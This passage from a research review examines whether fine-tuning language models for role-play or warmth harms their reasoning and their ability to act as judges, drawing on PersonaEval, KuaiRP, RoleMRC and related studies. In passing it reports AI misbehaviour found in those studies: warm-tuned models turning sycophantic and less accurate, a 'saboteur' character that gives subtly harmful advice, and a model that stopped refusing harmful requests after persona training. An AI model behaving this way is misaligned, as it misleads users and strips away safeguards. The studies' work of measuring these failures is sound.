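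The older model's character version was worse or no better on every measure. The size of the Brier scores suggests that Zhou and colleagues average the squared error over all the candidates, not only the chosen one. If so, a model that always gave four candidates 25% each would score 18.75. On Literary, Doubao-pro did slightly better than this, at 18.0, and its character version did worse, at 20.6.

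### What ByteDance's training contained

According to Zhou and colleagues, ByteDance fine-tuned a model on its mixture of role, dialogue and instruction data and gave it a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). The aim was for the model to keep a consistent persona, recognise social roles and infer identity as a dialogue went on. The system also emphasises memory across many turns and builds up a profile of the user.

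The training mixture includes "identity recognition" data. This may have taught the model something close to what PersonaEval tests, which would make the falls more surprising, or it may have taught the model to recognise its own assigned identity and answer "I'm Ron" when asked. Zhou and colleagues give no examples of this data, so it is unclear which reading is right.

Zhou and colleagues conclude in their abstract that reliable evaluation "requires more than task-specific tuning", but their comparison doesn't support such a broad claim. ByteDance built these models to hold conversations in character, and such a product can succeed without being able to pick a speaker from a list. To test task-specific tuning, Zhou and colleagues would have had to train a model on dialogues labelled with the right speaker, which they didn't do. The results better support their narrower conclusion that adding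 role knowledge is a poor way to build a judge.

### An explanation that nobody has tested on these models

Zhou and colleagues suggest that memorising role-related patterns "may interfere with the model's native reasoning ability", but they did not test this possible explanation. They did not give the four models a separate reasoning test or compare the starting models' analyses with those of the character versions.

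There was also no control model. If ByteDance had tuned Doubao-pro on the same amount of, say, customer-service dialogue, its accuracy might have fallen just as far. The cause would then be further tuning in general, not the role data. Outside researchers cannot easily make that comparison because the models are closed and the role data is private.

Several other explanations are at least as simple. One is that the models trained on role data may have written out less of their reasoning. PersonaEval prompts the model to analyse the dialogue step by step and then output probabilities in JSON. A model that has practised short replies in character may skip the analysis, which would lower its score even if it could still reason well when made to write the analysis out.

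Unusable answers counted as wrong could also explain some of the fall in accuracy, but the average rank of the right speaker limits how much. On Drama, the newer character version put the right speaker first on 34.1% of items and second on 32.7%. Its average rank of 2.12 implies that the speaker came third on about 20% of items and last on about 13%. If all of those last places were really unusable answers, accuracy on the usable answers would be 34.1/87.1, or 39%, still well below the starting model's 47.6%. If Zhou and colleagues instead left unusable answers out of the average rank, accuracy on the usable answers would be at most about 38%. By the same reasoning, unusable answers leave most of the older model's fall on Drama unexplained, but they could account for all of its 4.7-point fall on Literary.

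The system prompt could also matter. The character versions were probably trained on conversations that open with a character description. PersonaEval's prompt instead describes the model as an AI specialist in recognising roles, and the general versions were probably trained on more instructions of that kind.

Finally, ByteDance may have built a character model from an earlier version of the general model than the one tested, since companies update commercial models often. Zhou and colleagues name the version of Doubao-1.5-pro they used, but not the version of Doubao-pro or of either character model. The two versions of DeepSeek-V3 in the same study, about three months apart, differed by 5.3 points on Literary and 7.5 on Drama. A difference that large could explain all of the older model's fall on Literary and most of the newer model's, but only about half of either model's fall on Drama.

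Some of these explanations would be easy to check. A solved example in the prompt helped Qwen-max and DeepSeek-V3, but Zhou and colleagues did not try one with the Doubao models. If one example also closed most of the gap between Doubao-pro and its character version, the cause would more likely be a misunderstanding of the task than damaged reasoning. If the gap stayed the same when both models wrote analyses of similar length, the interference explanation would be more plausible.

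### The model that gave no usable answers

Zhou and colleagues also tried CoSER-Llama3.1-8B, an open role-play model that Wang and colleagues trained on the dataset behind the Literary track. The model did not follow the benchmark's instructions or produce usable output, so it has no score. Zhou and colleagues take this as further evidence that "role-specific training alone is insufficient" to build an evaluator.

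The failure shows that the model could not do the task as set, but it reveals little about how well the model can judge who is speaking. A usable answer must be valid JSON, with every character's full name copied exactly and probabilities that add up to 1. A person who understood the dialogue perfectly but answered only "Ron" would also fail.

It is also unclear whether role training caused the failure. Wang and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and Zhou and colleagues report no result for it. If that starting model produces valid answers to the same prompt, role training removed an ability. Otherwise, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 may have been too weak for the format.

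Wang and colleagues mixed about 100 million tokens of role-play data with an equal amount from Tulu 3, a public collection of general instruction data, to preserve the model's general abilities. They trained on the full mixture eight times. If role training did remove the model's ability to follow PersonaEval's format, the general data was not enough to prevent it.

Wang and colleagues also trained the model on a task that resembles role identification, which was to predict who would speak next, given the setting and the conversation so far. Unlike in PersonaEval, the model has to answer before it sees the line, so a good guess depends on whose turn it is and who has a reason to speak. Still, the model had practised naming speakers, which makes a problem with the format more plausible than a complete inability to do the task.

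Wang and colleagues had run into similar trouble. When they tested their models on existing benchmarks, the models tended to give short, conversational answers or decline to answer, so Wang and colleagues changed the prompts. For a personality test, they told the model that it was talking to an assessment expert and should give detailed answers with reasons. For two multiple-choice tests, they had the model think before choosing. With these changes, the models gave answers that the researchers could score.

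PersonaEval could test a role-tuned model that struggles to write JSON by asking for a single letter instead. A researcher could also avoid instructions by giving the model each candidate's profile in turn, measuring the probability it assigns to the line, and using Bayes' rule to find the most likely speaker. This would test whether the model has learned to tell characters apart.

Even a high score would need careful interpretation, because the model had probably seen many of the test lines during training, with the speaker named. Wang and colleagues trained it on 90% of the books in their dataset, leaving out the last tenth of each, and the Literary items come from the same dataset.

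### Role training helped on other character tests

The role-tuned model did better than its starting model on the tests with adapted prompts. InCharacter measures whether a model shows the right personality when it plays a character. LifeChoice tests whether it can tell what a character would decide, and the motivation test in CroSS tests whether it can tell why a character acted in a certain way. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the 8-billion-parameter models. The last column shows the model that Wang and colleagues trained without the characters' inner thoughts.

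| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | CoSER 8B | CoSER 8B, trained without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| InCharacter (single traits) | 65.0 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| LifeChoice | 61.1 | 69.5 | 59.9 |
| CroSS, motivation | 30.2 | 44.9 | 43.1 |

The 70-billion-parameter version also improved on all three, by between 3 and 7 points. So training on roles does not always make a model worse at understanding characters. The smaller model gained almost 15 points on recognising motives, which is much closer to a judge's work than writing dialogue is.

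That gain may overstate the improvement in understanding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far stronger general model than Llama 3.1 8B, scored only 30.6% on the same test, while GPT-4o scored 64.5%. Claude's low score suggests that something other than understanding, such as the answer format, can lower a model's score. Llama may have had the same problem, and fine-tuning may have fixed it. LifeChoice and CroSS also draw on novels, some of which may be in the training data.

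The LifeChoice scores are more informative about what to train on. The smaller model gained 8.4 points when the training data included characters' inner thoughts, but ended up slightly below its starting model without them. Thoughts such as "I don't want to dismiss Harry's concerns" connect a character's words to the reasons behind them, which spoken lines alone leave out, and the model can apply that connection when predicting a decision. The larger model gained almost as much without the thoughts, perhaps because it could already infer them. We don't know whether ByteDance's data contained thoughts. If it didn't, that might explain why its models lost accuracy where CoSER gained, but the difference between the tests might also explain it.

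### No replication so far

No other team appears to have published PersonaEval scores for both a role-tuned model and its starting model. The nearest recent work tests tuned models as role-players rather than as evaluators. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) used LoRA to train models to show particular personalities, then had other models infer the personality from the dialogue. The judges did better on dialogue from the untuned models, and neither of the two LoRA settings improved on the starting models.

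If that result holds more widely, personality tuning can fail even at its own purpose, which would make a benefit for judging less likely. But the experiment varied only two LoRA settings and always trained the same parts of the network. It also relied on model judges whose agreement with one another was mostly near the lower limit of what researchers accept. The judges had particular trouble telling "intuition" from "sensing", two opposed personality types. The low scores could therefore mean that the tuned models expressed their personalities poorly or that the judges misidentified them. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* recommends checking the verdicts against human experts.

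## Does role training lower a model's general ability?

If role training damages reasoning in general, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, a role-tuned model should do worse on tests unrelated to characters. Nobody appears to have published such tests for ByteDance's character models. Results for other models range from near-total loss of particular skills to small gains. Much of this variation comes from differences in the training data, the starting models and the skills tested.

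### A model that lost half its tool-use score

The largest loss of general ability appears in *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, which the Chinese video company Kuaishou published in September 2026. The KuaiRP team wanted a small model that could play characters in a game and call the game's tools. They started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to generate the characters' lines. They combined 50 character prompts with ten styles of simulated user and generated 20 dialogues for each pairing, which implies a training set of 10,000 dialogues, each 5 to 25 turns long. They do not mention including any general instruction data.

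The team compared LoRA with full-parameter SFT. With LoRA, the model picked up the dialogue format easily but learned little about the game's fictional world. It learned more at a higher learning rate, but it also overfitted. The team therefore chose full-parameter SFT and went through the data twice.

It then ran the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which gives a model a request and descriptions of some functions, and checks which functions the model calls. For example, if a model has a weather function, a question about the weather in Paris needs one call, a question about the weather in Paris and Rome needs two parallel calls, and a request for a joke needs none. The table gives the scores at each stage of training. Its last column shows the scores on a separate test of knowledge about the game's world.

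| Stage | Overall | Simple call | Choosing one function from several | Parallel calls | Recognising that no tool fits | Game knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 24.83 | 75.8 | 95.5 | 93.0 | 79.7 | 1.9 |
| After SFT | 12.53 | 71.9 | 94.5 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 38.1 |
| After RL | 12.55 | 71.3 | 96.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 34.3 |
| Distillation, stage 1 | 24.83 | 75.2 | 95.5 | 93.0 | 81.6 | 9.5 |
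| Distillation, stage 2 | 24.78 | 74.8 | 95.0 | 93.5 | 81.6 | 32.9 |

The overall figures look low even for the original model because each is a tenth of the sum of three component scores. A model could reach at most 30 on these components.

SFT halved the overall score, lowering it by 12.3 points. About 11.6 of those points were lost to failures on parallel calls and on recognising that no tool fits. The model could still make a simple call or choose the right function from several.

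A model that always made exactly one call would produce this pattern. The training dialogues included tool calls, and if they mostly showed one call at a time, the model may have learned to make one call whatever the request. That would be more a bad habit than a loss of understanding, but still a serious problem, since after SFT the model called a tool in 91% of the cases where none was suitable.

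These scores measure tool use. The KuaiRP team writes that narrow training also harms logical reasoning and instruction following, and that its final model retains its reasoning ability, but it reports no test of either claim. It also did not test the model as an evaluator. A judge could develop a similar habit, such as always naming a winner when the instructions allow a tie, but this is only an analogy.

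SFT helped mostly within the game. The model's consistency score rose from 85.1 to 90.9 out of 100 when it played the game's own characters, but only from 85.3 to 86.2 on a broader set of characters. When the team repeated its experiments on the newer Qwen3.5-9B, it found no stable improvement, because that model already played characters consistently. A developer who starts with a strong model may therefore take on the risk for little benefit.

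### How distillation restored the score

After SFT, the KuaiRP team used reinforcement learning to correct replies that were too long, badly formatted or repetitive. A reply earned a reward of 1 if it had none of these faults and 0 otherwise. This training improved the dialogue, but tool use stayed at its reduced level.

The team then went back to the original Qwen3-8B and made it the student, with the role-tuned model as its teacher. In the first stage, the student wrote its own replies to role-play prompts. For each token *y*ₜ that the student wrote after the text *s*ₜ, the reward was

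$$r_t = \log \nu(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where ν is the teacher's probability and π the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the reward was −2.3, and training made that token less likely. If both gave it 0.5, the reward was zero and the student hardly changed. This corrected the student's style where the two models disagreed and otherwise mostly left it alone. Tool use stood at 24.83, exactly the original score.

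The student learned few facts this way, and its game knowledge score reached only 9.5. A student that hasn't learned the name of a place in the game will almost never write that name, so the teacher has almost no chance to reward the student for using it.

The second stage used only prompts about the game's world and a different loss:

$$L_t = \sum_{v} \nu(v \mid s_t)\,\bigl[\log \nu(v \mid s_t) - \log \pi(v \mid s_t)\bigr]$$

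The sum covers the teacher's 64 most likely next tokens, whether or not the student wrote them. If the teacher gives a place name a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.0001, that token alone adds about 5.2 to the loss. Training therefore raises the name's probability even though the student would almost never have written it on its own. Game knowledge rose to 32.9, and tool use barely changed.

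With this method, the student may write something the teacher never would, which makes the teacher's next-token predictions unreliable. The team therefore gave later tokens less weight as the disagreement between the models accumulated. A total disagreement of 10 cut the weight to about 37%, and the weight never fell below 5% before rescaling. The team credits this change with recovering the game knowledge, but its table shows 32.86 with and without it for the 8-billion-parameter model. The 4-billion-parameter model did improve slightly, from 17.1 to 20.0.

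The final score of 32.9 is below the 38.1 measured after SFT, but the difference may be due to chance. The knowledge scores are all consistent with a 210-question test, and on a test of that size the gap is only about one standard error. The teacher scored 34.3 after reinforcement learning, only 1.4 points above the student, so the student learned nearly all it could from the teacher.

The KuaiRP team concludes that the loss of general ability is reversible, but the team taught the same role to an undamaged model by a gentler method rather than repairing the damaged one. The experiment shows that a model can learn to play these characters and keep its tool use, so the loss came from this SFT and is not inevitable in role-play.

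### Gains that depend on the starting model

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much more favourable result in *RoleMRC*. They wrote more than 10,000 character profiles with GPT-4o and used them to generate about 38,000 role-play examples. Some are free conversations. In others, the character answers questions about a passage, declines to answer questions beyond its knowledge, or follows extra rules such as a word limit.

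Their supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data had 80,000 examples: 24,000 of their own, 16,000 from RoleLLM's data and 40,000 general instructions. They trained all the weights for one pass through the data. They then made a second version of each model by applying direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

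One study tested its own models and three role-play models from other developers on nine general benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science, commonsense and instruction following. It concluded that every role-play model except Peach-9B-Roleplay kept its general abilities.

That conclusion depends on the starting models. Lu, Li and colleagues started from raw base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no instruction training. A raw model often fails a test because it doesn't follow the instructions. Almost any fine-tuning on questions and answers helps with that, and the gain can hide a loss elsewhere. The table shows average scores over the nine benchmarks and scores on two of them, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

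| Role-tuned model | Starting model | Average | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoleMRC, Llama, SFT | Llama-3.1-8B, raw | 38.1 → 42.2 | 49.0 → 56.2 | 17.8 → 12.8 |
| RoleMRC, Qwen, SFT | Qwen2.5-7B, raw | 50.2 → 49.8 | 78.7 → 78.5 | 36.8 → 32.7 |
| Peach-9B-Roleplay | Yi-1.5-9B, raw | 45.3 → 42.8 | 64.1 → 60.4 | 30.0 → 18.4 |
| Humanish-Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.9 → 50.6 | 77.4 → 71.7 | 34.1 → 33.4 |

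About two-thirds of the Llama model's gain came from one instruction-following test, IFEval, where its score rose from 16.7 to 42.1. Its MATH score was five points lower than even the raw model's. The Qwen model's average fell slightly after SFT, which contradicts the paper's written conclusion. Lu, Li and colleagues report gains of a little over one point for the DPO versions, but they measure these against the SFT models rather than the raw ones.

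Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 49.9, nearly eight points more than the role-tuned version. The role-tuned model never had Meta's instruction training, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of role training. Still, a developer choosing a general evaluator would do better with Meta's model, at least on these tests.

Humanish-Llama-3.1-8B allows a fairer test because its developer started from the instruction-tuned model. Its average rose by 0.7 points, but only because its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 12.7 to 21.7. Both GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model probably improved more at producing readable answers than at science. Without GPQA, the average fell by about 0.4 points. Its GSM8K score fell by 5.7 points, more than three standard errors.

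CharacterGLM-6B scored one point higher than ChatGLM2-6B, but Lu, Li and colleagues report only five of the nine tests for these models. Both scored about 24% on MMLU, a four-choice test of school and professional subjects. Random guessing would score about 25%, so MMLU can't show whether role training lowered the model's ability.

One of the nine benchmarks, MuSR, tests reasoning closer to what role identification needs. Models must work through long stories, including murder mysteries, and combine clues that the text doesn't connect. None of the role-tuned models clearly lost ability on MuSR, though they lost some in mathematics. The Qwen model went from 44.3 to 45.1, Humanish from 39.8 to 41.4 and Peach from 42.7 to 42.2, all within the variation expected by chance on 756 questions.

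### Playing both patient and therapist

*MentalArena* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2024), an older paper, even reports a gain in general ability. The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3-8B each play both a mental-health patient and a therapist. The therapist had to work out the patient's beliefs and habits from the conversation, and had to ask more questions if its account differed too much from the original patient description. The researchers then trained each model on its own conversations and the resulting diagnoses, treatments and medication plans.

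The test for forgetting used 21 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic problems, with 100 items from each. After training, the average score rose from 19.4 to 26.5 for GPT-3.5-turbo and from 17.9 to 21.1 for Llama-3-8B. These averages are hard to interpret because some task scores are negative. One is −100 for GPT-3.5-turbo both before and after training, which may reflect a problem with the scoring or the answer format.

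Li, Fung and colleagues suggest that simulating a patient's thinking could help with other reasoning, but they didn't test that explanation separately. Part of the training data was also diagnosis data, and choosing a diagnosis from a conversation is closer to classification than to acting. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of training on dialogue alone. It does show that a model can play roles and keep its general ability, at least in the case of these two older models.

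### Warm models make more mistakes

Standard benchmarks can also fail to detect a loss of ability. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer and found that they made more factual errors, although their scores on two common benchmarks mostly held steady. Their paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, first appeared in July 2025, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026.

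The training set contained 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound like a close and caring friend while keeping the facts the same. The researchers fine-tuned four open models, from Llama-8B to Llama-70B, with LoRA, and GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. They then compared the warm models with the originals on questions that had checkable answers but required the models to respond in their own words.

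Averaged over the five models, error rates rose by

- 8.6 percentage points on medical questions (MedQA)
- 8.4 points on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA)
- 5.4 points on questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation
- 4.9 points on trivia (TriviaQA).

The original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and warmth training added an average of 7.4 points across the tasks. The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract are larger than the average rise on any of the four tasks.

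Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes an example of such an error. A version of Mistral-Small trained to be warm was asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. Its reply included an apology for an earlier mix-up that had not happened, thanks to the user for pointing it out, and the answer John Swinney. The right answer is Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded.

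On MMLU and GSM8K, the warm models scored about the same as the originals, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who checked only these benchmarks would have concluded that warmth training was harmless for the other four models. Open-ended answers alone can't explain why the warm models made more errors on other tasks, since GSM8K also requires a written solution. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is still unknown which features of a task bring out the errors.

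They ran the kind of control experiment that Zhou and colleagues lacked, training three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of the test conditions. Fine-tuning alone therefore did not cause the warm models' higher error rates, and shorter replies explained little of the effect. A system prompt asking for warmth also raised error rates, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

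Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish training for warmth from role-play, because the model remains an AI assistant and only its manner changes. Their result may therefore not carry over to a model that plays a character such as Ron Weasley. But many commercial characters are companions that developers want to be warm. The warm models were also worse at resisting false statements, which an evaluator has to do when it grades text, though the researchers did not test them as evaluators.

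### Character training for assistants

Developers also give assistants broader characters, such as curious or humorous ones. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to adopt 11 such characters and concluded that the training had little or no effect on general ability.

The researchers began each character with about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model answered prompts while following these statements, and the small model answered the same prompts without them. The researchers then used DPO to train the small model to prefer the larger model's answers. Next, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on these texts. Both stages used LoRA.

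Three of the characters were tested for general ability on five multiple-choice tests. Training on a "loving" character and a "flourishing" one, which puts humanity's wellbeing first, changed most scores by only a few points. The third, a saboteur that gives subtly harmful advice, did much worse. Its MMLU score fell from 67.4 to 53.9 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 74.1 to 73.5 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Maiya and colleagues suggest that the saboteur's losses may be deliberate, since its training examples included subtly wrong answers. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this reading. Training on incorrect advice lowered MMLU scores across subjects, while training on malicious characters' replies left them almost unchanged. Incorrect content in the training examples seems to lower scores more than a malicious character does.

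Maiya and colleagues describe only the saboteur's losses as notable, but their table also shows Qwen 2.5 7B's TruthfulQA score falling from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing character and to 47.4 with the loving one. Both drops are about four standard errors. A kinder manner might explain these drops as well as the warm models' worse results on TruthfulQA. However, the loving character barely changed Llama's score and raised that of the third model, Gemma 3 4B, by 2.7 points.

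The tests also didn't require the models to write anything. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the listed answers, which measures what a model knows but not whether it can still reason through a problem or follow an output format. Maiya and colleagues call their tests an initial investigation and suggest programming and agent tasks as a next step.

### Why the results differ

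The studies vary in several ways at once, which makes it hard to attribute the differences to any one of them.

| Source | Training data | Weights trained | Model size | Effect on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KuaiRP* | Role-play in one game world | All | 8B | Tool use halved, then restored by distillation |
| *RoleMRC* | Half role-play, half general instructions (SFT) | All | 7B and 8B | Averages rose or held, MATH fell |
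| *MentalArena* | Patient and therapist dialogue, diagnoses, treatments | LoRA for Llama | 8B and GPT-3.5-turbo | Average rose |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Ordinary chats in a warm style | LoRA, except GPT-4o | 8B to GPT-4o | Two benchmarks mostly held, factual errors rose |
| Maiya and colleagues | Character replies and reflections | LoRA | 4B to 8B | Little change, except for the saboteur and Qwen's TruthfulQA |

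The data mix could explain why KuaiRP and RoleMRC had different results. Both teams trained all the weights of similarly sized models, but half of RoleMRC's SFT examples were general instructions, while KuaiRP's came from a single game. But the teams ran different tests, so RoleMRC's models might also have failed at parallel tool calls.

Narrow training can cause large losses even when it involves no role-play. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT on other kinds of tasks lowered general scores by 33.2 points on average and hard instruction-following scores from 50.1% to 21.3%. KuaiRP's loss could therefore be ordinary forgetting that any narrow data would have caused. Among these studies, only Ibrahim and colleagues ran a control that separates the effect of a persona from that of further training.

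LoRA alone doesn't explain why the character-trained models mostly kept their scores. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) also used LoRA to train models on data about human behaviour, and it found large losses. GSM8K scores fell significantly in six of eight models, while scores on language and cognitive tasks stayed within about two points on average. This training resembles role-play because the model learns to respond as people do, including by making mistakes.

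Larger models seem to lose less on standard benchmarks. In the same experiment, GSM8K scores fell by 25 points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by 12 for one with 14 billion. Among the models trained for warmth, only the smallest scored lower on MMLU. But warmth training increased factual errors in all five models, including GPT-4o, so larger models can still get worse in other ways.

Whether role training appears to lower general ability probably depends most on the choice of test. Math scores fell in several of these experiments, while commonsense and story reasoning held up better, and averaging over many benchmarks hid the difference. None of the teams tested whether their models had become worse at judging.

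ByteDance's training mixture included instruction tuning, so its models may have kept their scores on ordinary benchmarks while becoming worse at recognising speakers, much as the warm models kept their MMLU scores but made more factual errors. ByteDance's models may instead have lost reasoning ability more widely. Comparing each Doubao model with its character version on MuSR and GSM8K would help show which happened.

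## Why might learning to play a role interfere with reasoning?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that memorised role patterns interfere with a model's reasoning, but they don't say how. Role training might overwrite weights that the model needs for reasoning. It might leave the ability intact but change how the model reads a prompt, formats an answer or works through a problem. It might also give the model a character's beliefs. Several of these could happen at once. The difference matters because a better prompt can fix some of them, while others require a different model.

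### Overwriting weights

A model uses the same weights for every task. When SFT adjusts them to make a character's next line more likely, it may also change how the model does arithmetic or weighs evidence about who is speaking. The training loss is computed only on the training examples, so it doesn't penalise damage to other abilities. Researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

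If this happens, a role-tuned model should do worse on logic problems that have nothing to do with characters, and changing the prompt should not restore its earlier scores. Larger weight changes should also tend to do more damage.

But the size of the weight changes is a poor guide to forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained a small image classifier on one task and measured how much it forgot of another. The size of the weight changes accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on the measure, while the change in the classifier's outputs accounted for 96%. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) compared language-model training runs that caused severe forgetting with runs that did not, and found no noticeable difference in how far the weights had moved. A small change to important weights could still do a lot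 of harm, but the measure in *RL's Razor* that counted changes more heavily if they mattered for the old task still accounted for only 58% of the variation.

Role training doesn't always damage general reasoning. *RoleCDE* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make decisions that fit a role. It reports only minor changes on four general tests, apart from a moderate drop for Llama on GPQA. Both models could already follow instructions before the role training, unlike the raw models Lu and colleagues used in *RoleMRC*, so the result is easier to interpret. But general tests can miss a narrower loss, as they did with the models trained for warmth.

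### Misreading the task

A general model has to infer from the prompt what kind of text to write. PersonaEval prompts resemble role-training prompts because both contain character profiles and dialogue. A role-tuned model may therefore treat the test partly as role-play, even if it is still able to work out who is speaking. If so, its accuracy should recover when the prompt makes the task clearer, or after brief retraining.

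In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can stop answering questions correctly even though it still stores the answers. They invented 200,000 people with six facts each, such as a birthday and a university. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then on questions about the same people, and finally on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

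The researchers then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy returned to nearly 100% if they did this within the first 150 steps of the new training, and to 96% if they waited until the end. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept nearly all the facts and lost only the ability to produce them when asked. The new training may have overwritten the remaining few per cent.

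Another of their experiments trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on something close to a persona. The model initially refused every harmful request in a safety test. After training on ten examples that gave it the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent", it refused none. Training on ten refusals then brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that its ability to refuse had survived, because ten examples might be enough to teach a model to refuse from scratch.

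Both experiments tested recall or refusal, not reasoning. Half of the old questions is also a large amount to retrain on. Changing the prompt is a cleaner test because it leaves the weights unchanged, so any ability that returns must already have been there. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that a model's grasp of which task it is doing often extends only a few tokens into its response. If so, a researcher could write the first few words of an analysis and see whether the model continues it.

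The CoSER models needed adapted prompts before they gave answers that researchers could score, which is some indirect evidence that role-tuned models misread tasks. But nobody appears to have tested whether a new prompt closes the gap between a role-tuned evaluator and its starting model.

### Losing the answer format

An evaluator has to follow instructions about its output, such as returning valid JSON, using a five-point scale or allowing ties. Role-play replies seldom contain any of these, so a model trained on role-play may become worse at producing them. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* illustrates this with MathIF, a test in which a model has to solve a maths problem and also obey a rule such as writing only in lowercase. Failing at either can spoil the whole response.

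If format is the main problem, most of the extra errors should be unusable answers, and accuracy should recover when the researcher asks for a single letter.

Results from Joshi and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, tool use or bar-exam questions, and measured the effect on nine other kinds of task. Most of the loss was on tasks that required a written response, including instruction following, code and mathematics. Scores on tests with fixed options, such as MMLU, fell less. The tool-use losses in *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* were similarly selective.

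However, mathematics and code also need several steps of working, so these losses could come from weaker written reasoning rather than a forgotten format. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both written and multiple-choice form to distinguish these explanations.

For ByteDance's models, format can't be the whole explanation, because unusable answers leave most of the older model's fall on Drama unexplained.

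### Writing less reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, it can use each step as input for the next. Role-play examples usually go straight to the character's reply, so SFT on them trains the model to skip this reasoning. A model trained this way should write less or worse reasoning, but remain accurate when it does reason properly.

In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) found early evidence of such interference outside role-play. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions, commonsense reading questions or grade-school maths. Only the maths examples included worked steps. They then tested the models on MedQA, MedMCQA, CosmosQA and GSM8K.

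When asked to reason step by step, all three models did worse on GSM8K after fine-tuning. The losses were generally larger for Llama than for GPT-4. But when asked for the answer alone, the GPT models improved on most datasets, so fine-tuning seems to have harmed their written reasoning more than their underlying ability. Llama also lost accuracy on GSM8K without written steps, so fine-tuning may have harmed its underlying ability too.

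One example shows how reasoning can get worse without getting shorter. The question describes a man with contact lenses, eye pain and blurry vision. The original Llama worked through his age, his job and the possible infections, but then chose a different diagnosis from the one it had argued for. The fine-tuned version repeated in step after step that the condition was serious and needed immediate attention.

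Lobo and colleagues also cut the models' reasoning short after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps and asked for an answer. If the answer was the same as with the full reasoning, the remaining steps probably had little influence. Fine-tuning Llama on medical or commonsense questions made its answers stay the same more often, which suggests that they depended less on the written reasoning. Fine-tuning made little difference to GPT-4 on this measure.

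Newer models that learned to reason at length can also stop doing so after further training. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) used LoRA to train four such models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on chemistry questions. The training answers included explanations but not the separate block of reasoning that these models normally write before answering.

After this training, Qwen3-8B wrote valid reasoning for only 60% of maths problems from GSM8K. It answered 98% of those problems correctly but only 80% of all problems, which implies an accuracy of about 53% on those without valid reasoning. Some of that gap could arise because the model skipped its reasoning on harder problems, but its high accuracy where it did reason is evidence against a broad loss of mathematical ability.

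The effect depended on the model and on how the training data represented the missing reasoning. Nemotron-7B kept its reasoning on almost all the maths problems. Qwen3-8B avoided most of its decline on maths when the empty reasoning block was left out of the loss calculation, so that training no longer rewarded the model for writing nothing there.

Reasoning often disappeared most completely on the subject the model was trained on. On chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B stopped writing any valid reasoning, while its accuracy kept rising. A role-tuned model might therefore skip reasoning most often on prompts that resemble role-play, including prompts that ask it to judge role-play.

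Role-play developers may even have a reason to discourage reasoning. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) tested models on six role-play benchmarks and found that step-by-step reasoning could make their role-play worse. It could draw their attention away from the role and make their language less like the character's. Models that had learned to reason by copying DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the models they were built from. A developer who selects for good acting could therefore end up with a model that reasons less.

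But whether role-play interferes with reasoning may depend on the kind of reasoning. *Thinking in Character* (2025) trained models to reason from the character's emotions and motives, which improved their role-play. Such reasoning might also help a judge understand a character, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Adopting the character's beliefs

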